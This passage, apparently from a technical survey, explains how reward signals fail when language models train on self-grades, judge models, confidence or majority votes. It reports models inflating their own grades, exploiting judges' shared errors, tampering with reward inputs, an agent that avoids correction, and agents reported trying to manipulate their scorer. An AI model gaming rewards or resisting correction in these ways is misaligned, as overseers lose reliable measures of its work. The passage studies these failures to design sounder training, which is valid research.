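The proof describes the best policy, which training may or may not reach. To find out, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For summaries, they measured accuracy with ROUGE, a score based on overlap with a reference summary. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

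- Control: the model answers, and its reward is the measured accuracy.
- Honest: the model answers and grades itself, but its reward is still the measured accuracy.
- Selfgrade: the model answers and grades itself, and the grade is its reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed payoff relatively more attractive early in training.

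The grades were still not accurate when they no longer affected the reward. In the Honest condition, inflation was about 0.55 on summaries, although it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Africa and Ting attribute this to overconfidence that the models already had. That is plausible, since nothing in that condition rewarded accurate grades. But ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that is worded differently from the reference, so the metric may account for part of the 0.55. The accuracy comparison is stronger evidence because it uses the same scale throughout. The self-graded model's summaries scored about a quarter as high as the control's.

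Rewarding a model's self-assigned grades doesn't always destroy its skill at the task. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. The experiment is also small, and Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They warn that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

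### The delusion box and reward tampering

Ring and Orseau described the theory behind this experiment in 2011, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. An agent whose reward is part of what it observes can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1.

The agent can prefer using the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), so using it is better whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 67% when r̄ = 0.5.

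Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. Another is rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly, and it programs the box to show a predictable sequence. The third seeks knowledge, and it is the only one of the four with a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. These arguments concern idealised agents that no computer could run, so they show what each agent has an incentive to do but not how soon a real system would do it.

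Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an agent can corrupt its reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains the rule. In input tampering, it leaves the rule alone and falsifies the information. They illustrate both in a small grid where the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area:

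- Tampering with the function: certain squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything.
- Tampering with the input: certain squares add fake diamonds to what the agent sees, like pictures taped to its camera lens. The best policy is to fill the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

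Tampering with the reward rule and tampering with its input require different protections. Locking the scoring program protects the rule, but it doesn't stop a self-driving car from using a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Self-grading is an extreme case of input tampering because the agent writes the whole input.

### Judges that share the agent's errors

A designer can prevent self-grading by having a separate model with frozen weights grade the agent. The agent can't change this judge, but the judge may still accept the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when language models marked one another's answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from the same provider. This happened because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

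Training can make the overlap worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using frozen judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it.

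One of these combinations paired a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a judge of 3 billion. The judge accepted 36% of the model's wrong answers at the start and 78% after 100 to 150 training steps. Over 150 steps, its acceptance of held-out answers rose from 69% to 90%, while their accuracy went from 61% to 59%. The same model gained about 5 percentage points when the known answers set the reward, so the judge was the problem. (A model of 0.5 billion parameters showed no clear gain even with the known answers, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence against judges.)

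The accepted errors can be simple arithmetic mistakes. In one solution, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Training did not change the judge's weights, but it moved the model towards the kinds of wrong answer that the judge already accepted. Statistical independence found before training may therefore no longer hold afterwards.

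Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The average correlation between frontier judges and open-weight ones (models anyone can download) was only 0.07. A mixed panel may therefore be more informative than a panel of the strongest judges, although the open-weight judges were less accurate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that no panel can, by itself, rank errors that all its members endorse.

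Training can also pass judges' shared doubts about correct answers on to a model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for an abstention. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 98% of new questions about former capitals it had previously known. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

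The same study shows that a reward signal can work without being statistically independent of the agent. Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed vote, taken from the model's own samples before training, and rewarded the model for giving the majority answer or for abstaining where the samples disagreed. On new questions, the result was within 0.2 points out of 100, on average, of training with the answer key. The vote shared the model's errors, but training couldn't change the vote. It worked because the task was mainly to act on uncertainty that the model already had. Even graders that knew the answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. A signal that shares the agent's errors can teach the agent to use what it knows, but can't correct its confident mistakes. A vote that the model recomputes during training is riskier, because the model can then change its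 own reward.

### Why a value function is different

A critic's estimate of future reward is also the agent's own prediction, and most methods that use a critic train it partly on its own later estimates, which is known as bootstrapping. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the critic moves V(s) towards the target

r + γV(s′)

A critic can safely use its own estimates in its training targets, at least in simple cases, because the reward r comes from outside the agent. Suppose a situation repeats forever with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, so its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the critic's first estimate is 50, its first target is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and the next is 42.4. Each full update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate approaches 10.

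If the critic's own estimate V replaces the reward, the target becomes V + 0.9V, so an estimate of 50 becomes 95, then 180.5. It keeps growing because the target no longer includes the outside reward, which was the only part that didn't depend on the estimate. Human judgements of value cause harm for a related reason when a learning method treats them as reward.

An inflated estimate does little for the policy either. A higher estimate for the current situation lowers the advantage of whatever the agent does there. Overrating the next situation does draw the agent to it, but the agent then receives only the real reward, and the estimate falls. Because this correction requires visits, an estimate can stay inflated for a long time if the agent rarely reaches the situation or learns only from old records. The critic also can't fix a bad reward, so if the reward is a grade the agent inflates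 for itself, a well-trained critic accurately predicts the inflated grade.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A prediction can affect the reward directly if the designer scores it against what happened. Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The Brier score, used as a reward, is −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. When the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

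E(c, p) = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

Its slope with respect to c is 2p(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)c, which simplifies to 2(p − c). The expected reward rises with c when c is below p and falls when c is above p, so the best confidence to state is p. Stating any other confidence lowers the expected reward by (c − p)². A rule that makes the true probability the best report is called a proper scoring rule. Unlike in self-grading, claiming a confidence of 1 raises the reward only if an outside check finds the answer right.

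But the Brier reward can favor a model that doesn't try to answer. When the model's stated confidence c equals its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero if the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. For a model with a 40% chance of answering correctly, the expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.24. If it instead writes "Unknown" and states a confidence of 0, the checker marks the answer wrong and the model gets 0, a higher reward for a report that is perfectly calibrated but useless.

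Adding 1 point for a correct answer removes this incentive. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below zero and rises with the chance of being right. The weights matter, however. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half:

| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | "Unknown", confidence 0 |
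| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1 if correct, plus the Brier score | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 if correct, plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple test for such schemes. If the rule is proper, the model has no incentive to give up as long as, when confidence is almost zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under the Brier score alone, the correct answer earns about −1 and the wrong one about 0, so the scheme fails. With 1 point added for correctness, both earn about 0, so it passes. If the Brier term is then doubled, they earn about −1 and 0 again, so it fails.

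They then trained several models under these schemes. With the Brier score alone, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct was close to zero on all four datasets. With the balanced scheme, it was close to the accuracy from a plain reward for correctness. The doubled scheme gave mixed results:

| Dataset | Correctness only | Balanced Brier | Doubled Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigMath, hard questions | 32% | 31% | 32% |
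| DeepMath-103K, hard questions | 42% | 40% | 0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard questions | 21% | 20% | 10% |

The questions in HotpotQA-Modified are about a set of texts from which the researchers removed two at random. The model lost a larger share of its accuracy on the hard questions than on the easy ones, as the theory predicts, because giving up yields a higher reward than trying only when the chance of success is low. By the end of training, it answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

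The BigMath result shows that a model with an incentive to game its reward won't always do so. The model got only about a third of the hard questions right, so giving up should often have raised its reward there too, yet its accuracy barely changed. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when such gaming appears to future work. A designer who uses a scheme that passes the test doesn't need to know the answer.

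### When an agent can influence an outside measurement

A capable agent may also learn to influence a measurement that someone else makes. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately capable program tries to win, but a sufficiently capable one could make its sensors report a win instead. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, add that an agent cannot learn from any observation whether it should bring about the situation that the reward represents or cause the reward itself to be sent. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), agents in an incident at OpenAI tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt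 (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the testing organisation METR.

An outside signal isn't automatically independent, but self-grading is still worse. A self-grading agent can raise its reward from the first training step, while an agent with an outside scorer must first find a way to influence it. Whether a measurement is independent therefore depends on the agent, and a more capable agent can learn to influence a signal that a weaker one could not. Everitt and colleagues expect that isolating or encrypting the reward process will not work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

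One way to prevent reward tampering is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function for later steps doesn't make a plan look better. In one example, an agent collects rocks and diamonds in a grid, and its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until a visit to the user corrects it. One version of the agent takes into account that the correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another version ignores that effect, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Preventing tampering can therefore also make an agent resist legitimate changes, unless the designer chooses the version carefully.

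To deal with false inputs, the reward can depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its camera lens can still have an accurate belief about where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are the internal state of a neural network.

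Everitt and Hutter suggest using the reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Their agent predicts both the reward its sensors will report and the reward the designer would give, based on its current beliefs about the designer's aims. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. If a chess program were to tamper with its sensor, a reported reward of 1 would be nearly certain, but the second prediction would still allow for a lost position. The predictions would disagree, so the program may not tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent has no incentive to wirehead, but how to specify its initial beliefs reliably remains an open question.

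All these methods need an agent that evaluates its plans with an explicit reward function or explicit beliefs. Language models are usually trained without this step, since training reinforces whatever came before a high reward. Everitt and colleagues say the next task is to turn their principles into practical algorithms. Until then, the reward's independence from the agent depends mostly on what the agent can access.

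For the coding agent, that means running the tests on another machine after the attempt has ended, using copies of the tests and scoring program that the agent could never read or edit. The patch's code runs during the tests, so the designer also has to prevent it from overwriting the results. People should write the tests from the original bug reports, because a model similar to the agent may make the same errors. The designer should try to break these protections again whenever a more capable model replaces the agent.

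## What happens when language models are trained on their own confidence or consensus

People have to write or check a reference answer for every training problem, and as models approach expert level, fewer people can do this reliably. A model's own responses take much less work to collect, and they carry some information about correctness. For example, an answer that appears in seven of eight attempts is usually more likely to be right than one that appears once. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reviews more than a dozen methods that turn this kind of agreement, or the model's confidence, into a reward.

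A model can raise these rewards without improving its answers, by giving the same answer more often or by becoming more confident in whatever it writes. It can't raise them just by writing "10 out of 10", as it can with a self-assigned grade.

### Five self-derived rewards

He et al. tested five such rewards. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the response, y_t is the token at position t, and π_t is the model's probability distribution over tokens at that position. H is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

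| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement between responses |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ D_KL(U ‖ π_t) | Token distributions far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | Low entropy at each token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log π_t(y_t) | A high average log-probability for the chosen tokens |
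| Sequence probability | Π π_t(y_t) | A high probability for the whole response |

A designer can compute the last four from a single response. Majority voting needs several responses and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

### How majority voting sharpens a model

Training on majority votes sharpens a model, which means that it moves probability towards answers the model already favours. He and colleagues derive this from the KL-penalised objective. In round k, the current model π_k answers a prompt x several times, and the most common answer serves as the label. The reward r(y) is 1 for a response y that ends in this answer and 0 for any other. The best policy for this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from π_k, is

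π*(y | x) = π_k(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The exponential is e^(1/β) for responses with the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / Z, with Z = p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p

and every other answer's probability is its old value divided by Z. In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right.

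Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.35, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With β = 1, Z is 0.40 × 2.718 + 0.60 = 1.687 in the first round. If each update reaches its optimum, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
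| After round 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| After round 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After round 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward is the probability of the majority answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 0.35 to 0.04. If the labels were the true answers, the same three updates would raise accuracy from 0.35 to 0.92.

The penalty does little to stop this because it is computed relative to the latest model in each round. If the reference were the frozen starting model, the optimum would stay at 0.64 in this example, but only because β is large. At β = 0.1, the optimum is above 0.999 even with a frozen reference.

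He and colleagues prove that repeating the process drives the majority answer's probability to 1. In the limit, the model produces only responses with that answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The majority answer in the first round remains the majority answer in every later round.
- Every update makes progress. The theorem states this as an increase in p at every round, but the proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Without it, p could keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts and never reach 1.

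Real training takes one gradient step per round, which covers only a fraction η of that distance. Near the end, each step multiplies the combined probability of the other answers by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1, that factor is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for updates that cover a tenth of the distance, so partial updates need more rounds to reach the same result.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem never changed. Its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% within 50 steps on all four problems.

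Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, so the first assumption is less secure. In a vote among eight responses from the model in the example, the correct answer gets more votes than the leading wrong one about 36% of the time. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied such close contests in *The Race Is Decided Early!* by training three models on multiple-choice questions, mostly one question at a time. They found that sampling noise in the first few votes largely decides which answer wins. Once an answer led clearly, further votes widened its lead, and none of the 1,792 answers that reached 95% in their longer runs lost the lead afterwards.

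The noise can help the model when its leading answer is wrong and the runner-up is right, which was the case for one of the models on 113 of the 500 questions. Hwang and colleagues could also forecast before training which answer would win, using the starting probabilities and the way the model's parameters link its answers. Their forecasts were better than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the results. But their questions had single-letter answers, and they leave long reasoning to future work.

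### Early gains and later collapse

Sharpening improves accuracy when a model's favoured answers are mostly right. To see how long this lasts, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. They tested both versions on problems from three mathematics competitions. Early in training, the version trained on votes matched or beat the other. Later, the reward for the version trained on votes kept rising while its accuracy fell.

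They then varied the randomness of the sampling, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. Training eventually made the model worse under nearly every setting. Even a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their comparison of starting models doesn't clearly show this. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, did not collapse during the run, and more than 80% of its rewards agreed with the true answers throughout. It might have collapsed in a longer run.

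The five rewards also failed in different ways, which the formulas help to explain:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- Sequence probability led to very short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets about 0.00003.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 has an average log-probability of −0.105. Adding 300 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with probability 0.999, raises the average to −0.027.

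He et al. suggest that averaging log-probabilities over the length of the response would reduce the bias towards short responses. But trajectory-level entropy is already that average, and it produced the repetition, so correcting the length bias this way can introduce another fault.

In a smaller experiment, He et al. chose 25 problems at random from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and trained the same small Qwen model separately on each one for 100 rounds, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether this answer was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

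### How training on one problem affects others

Training a model on a wrong answer to one problem can help it solve another. In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. The test was favourable, because these were the two problems the model had learned to solve in the 25-problem study. The result still counts against the idea that training only strengthens what a model already prefers on each problem, since wrong votes should then make it worse overall.

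Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the updates computed from many problems and applies the sum to one set of parameters. They found that a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and wrong votes matter mainly if their errors add up across problems. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, while the useful part of the update grows with the batch.

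Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by measuring the cosine similarity between the update from votes and the update from true answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. After correcting for sampling noise, they estimated it at about 1 for every model. They then corrupted the true labels in two ways, and the pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the estimate stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and at about 30% it was slightly negative.

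The benefit carried over to new problems. Before training, the majority answer of Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on true answers still did better, as these results for all 500 problems show:

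| Measure on MATH-500 | Change with votes | Change with true answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a single response | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority among 64 responses | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Voting gave nearly the same improvement in single responses, but about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. This is roughly what we would expect from sharpening, because most of the gain came from making single responses agree with the majority answer, which was often already right.

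Freezing the votes would stop the model from changing its own reward. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, produced a much smaller part of the update that true answers would give.

The cancellation works only while the errors have no common direction. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how one could develop. Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers, and z_i is the log-odds that the model gives the first answer to problem i. Each z_i depends partly on a parameter that affects only that problem and partly on one shared by all of them, such as a general preference for one answer. The strength of the shared part is λ. On average, training then changes z_i at the rate

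(η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · average of F over all problems

where η is the learning rate and F(z) is the average push from a vote towards the answer the model already prefers. The first term sharpens each problem separately, and it becomes weaker as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all problems in the same direction and doesn't weaken with N.

If the model initially favours one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, the pushes in the second term cancel at first. Sampling noise soon creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as most problems are undecided. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them. In one simulation, with λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of 62% on every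 problem, the critical number was about 540.

Ding also trained small neural networks to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ordinary networks collapsed more often when trained on more problems. A version in which any shared preference cancelled out never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared preference back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks. The theory is less useful for prediction, because forecasts based on the starting network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

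Wilson et al. and Ding may be describing different stages of the same process. Wilson et al. trained for only about 20 steps, but over nine successive steps, the errors from wrong votes accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Hwang et al. also saw questions influence one another in language models. When they trained on sets of 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of the questions, compared with the 83% expected if the questions were trained separately.

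Ding tried to prevent collapse by rewarding variety in the answers across problems. The networks stopped giving one answer to everything, but they settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and their accuracy still fell to chance. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which training updates the reasoning but not the tokens of the final answer. It also argues that without this change, majority voting inevitably leads to a single answer for all inputs, but experiments with small training sets suggest that this claim is too strong.

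### Where self-derived rewards have helped

Several research groups report large gains from self-derived rewards. Wilson and colleagues cite results for TTRL, a 2025 majority-vote method that trains a model on unlabelled test problems. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could earn the full majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every problem. They therefore developed CoVo, which also takes into account the reasoning before the answer. At each step of a response, CoVo measures to which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. The reward is higher when the steps consistently favour the response's own final answer, because they found this pattern more often in correct responses. A second component of the reward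 encourages varied reasoning.

Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH-500 after training with CoVo, and 51.8% after training on true answers with a standard method. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo, higher than with two of the standard methods that used true answers. These results show that a self-derived reward can match true answers for a while, but they don't rule out a later decline, since the majority-vote model in He and colleagues' experiment also matched its counterpart early on.

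Small training sets may prevent the decline. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of the 17,000 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 and always collapsed with 512. They suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises them without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value after training on 512. Another explanation, from Ding's theory, is that a few problems settle before a shared preference can take over.

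Test-time training is the most promising use of rewards based on a model's own confidence or consensus. He et al. trained a model on the 40 unlabelled problems of one competition, and its accuracy rose and then stayed stable, both on those problems and on a different competition.

A model can avoid collapse and still give wrong answers. In another run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. The model still improved on two competitions, but after 100 steps its majority answers to all 32 problems were still wrong, and it gave those wrong answers more and more consistently. In test-time training, the model trains on the problems the user wants solved, so even a stable run can leave the user with confident errors.

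The time to collapse may also be a useful measurement. If sharpening helps only while a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a model that starts with better knowledge should last longer. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which less than 1% of the rewards match the true rewards. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. Testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training.

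He and colleagues say the test needs no true answers, but their definition compares the model's rewards with the true rewards. A designer would therefore need an answer key for at least some problems, or another way to detect collapse. Seven models is also a small sample. Within those limits, this is a sensible use of a self-derived reward, because the designer can discard the collapsed model and keep the measurement.

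### External checks and self-verification

For longer training, He and colleagues recommend rewards from outside the model that don't require people to label each problem. One source is existing text. A training program can hide the next part of a document and reward the model for predicting it, so the document provides the answer. Another source is any task where checking a solution is much easier than finding one:

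- To check a program, a computer can run it on test inputs.
- To check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, proof-checking software can verify every step.
- To check an antiderivative, a computer can test it numerically at a few points.
- To check an answer in the number game Countdown, a computer can evaluate the expression. If the task is to make 43 from 2, 5 and 9, finding 5 × 9 − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes two operations.

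These checks don't become less accurate as the model becomes more confident, and they can reward a correct answer that the model rarely gives. In the example with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, a vote strengthens the wrong answer in most rounds, while an external check would strengthen the correct one whenever it appeared. He and colleagues describe such checks as equally reliable however sophisticated the model's outputs become, but this is too optimistic in general because a verifier may cover only part of the task or contain errors that a more capable model can exploit.

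Their own experiment used a less independent check, in which the model judged its own solutions. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Each model proposed an expression, then answered a separate prompt asking whether the expression was correct, and that answer determined the reward. This worked much better than rewarding trajectory-level entropy. The model's judgments became less accurate around step 200 as it began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

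Self-verification of this kind isn't an independent signal, because the same network produces the solution and the verdict. A model that miscalculates 5 × 9 while solving a puzzle may make the same mistake while checking it. The verdicts also weren't reliable for every model. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned successfully with only one of the two checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

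Self-verification probably worked here because checking was much easier than solving. The model could recognise correct expressions that it seldom found, so its verdicts contained information that a majority vote would have missed. That advantage shrinks when checking is nearly as hard as solving, as it often is for a long informal argument. When checking is as easy as it is in Countdown, a few lines of code can do it exactly, so there is little reason to base the reward on the model's verdicts.

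## Checking that a proxy means what its numbers say

A signal from outside the agent can still be wrong. Unit tests miss bugs, answer checkers reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, and reward models learn from a limited set of human judgements. Before relying on a reward of 0.8, a designer needs to know how often responses with that score are good.

A proxy is calibrated if its values match how often responses meet the true objective. If 1,000 responses get a score of 0.8, about 800 of them should be correct. In symbols,

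P(correct | score = v) = v

for every value v that the proxy produces. Calibration always refers to a particular set of responses, and the set that matters is whatever the agent produces at that point in training. If a proxy is calibrated on the responses of two policies, each policy's average reward equals its success rate, so the policy with the higher reward really is better.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with this one:

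- Correlation measures how closely the score and the true objective rise and fall together. A proxy that gives 0.99 to every correct response and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect correlation with correctness, but its calibration is terrible.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. If 60% of responses are correct, a proxy that gives every response 0.6 is calibrated, but it can't rank them and provides no learning signal.
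- The agent's own calibration compares its stated confidence with how often it is right. Proper scoring rules encourage this, but they don't make an outside reward accurate.

A proxy with perfect ranking accuracy puts every response in the right order, but it can still give the better policy a lower average score, as can happen with capped rewards.

Developers often judge reward models by ranking accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that ranking accuracy may not reflect how well a reward model works in training. It also reports that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the responses changes.

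### What a verifier's errors do to the reward

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and an accepted answer earns 1. A policy that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A policy that is right 60% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and one that is right 70% of the time earns 0.66. The numbers are off, but the better policy still earns more. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general formula. If FP is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects,

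expected reward = (1 − FP − FN) · p + FP

Random errors leave the ranking of policies unchanged as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, the reward contains no information about correctness, and above 1 training favours wrong answers. Even when the ranking is unchanged, random errors slow learning. With rates that sum to 0.2, for example, they shrink the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 0.8 and add noise.

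A designer who knows both rates can correct the reward r by replacing it with (r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN). In the example, an accepted answer then earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125, and the average reward equals p. Cai and colleagues note that this correction has no effect if training then subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, because those steps cancel any shift or rescaling. They therefore apply their corrections after those steps.

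The formula assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts one kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. A policy that always gives this kind of answer earns 0.95, compared with 0.58 for honest work that is right 60% of the time. Even a policy that is always right earns only 0.90, so the reward is highest for a policy that is never right. Real verifiers can have similar weaknesses. Cai and colleagues cite findings that language models acting as judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

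Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on format. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats but 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. Training with this verifier lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, although the false positive and false negative rates summed to less than 1 for every format. With either of their two corrections, the model averaged between 31% and 32% after training. Both corrections assume constant error rates, which this verifier did not have, so even a rough estimate of its errors was useful here.

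### Why a calibration check expires

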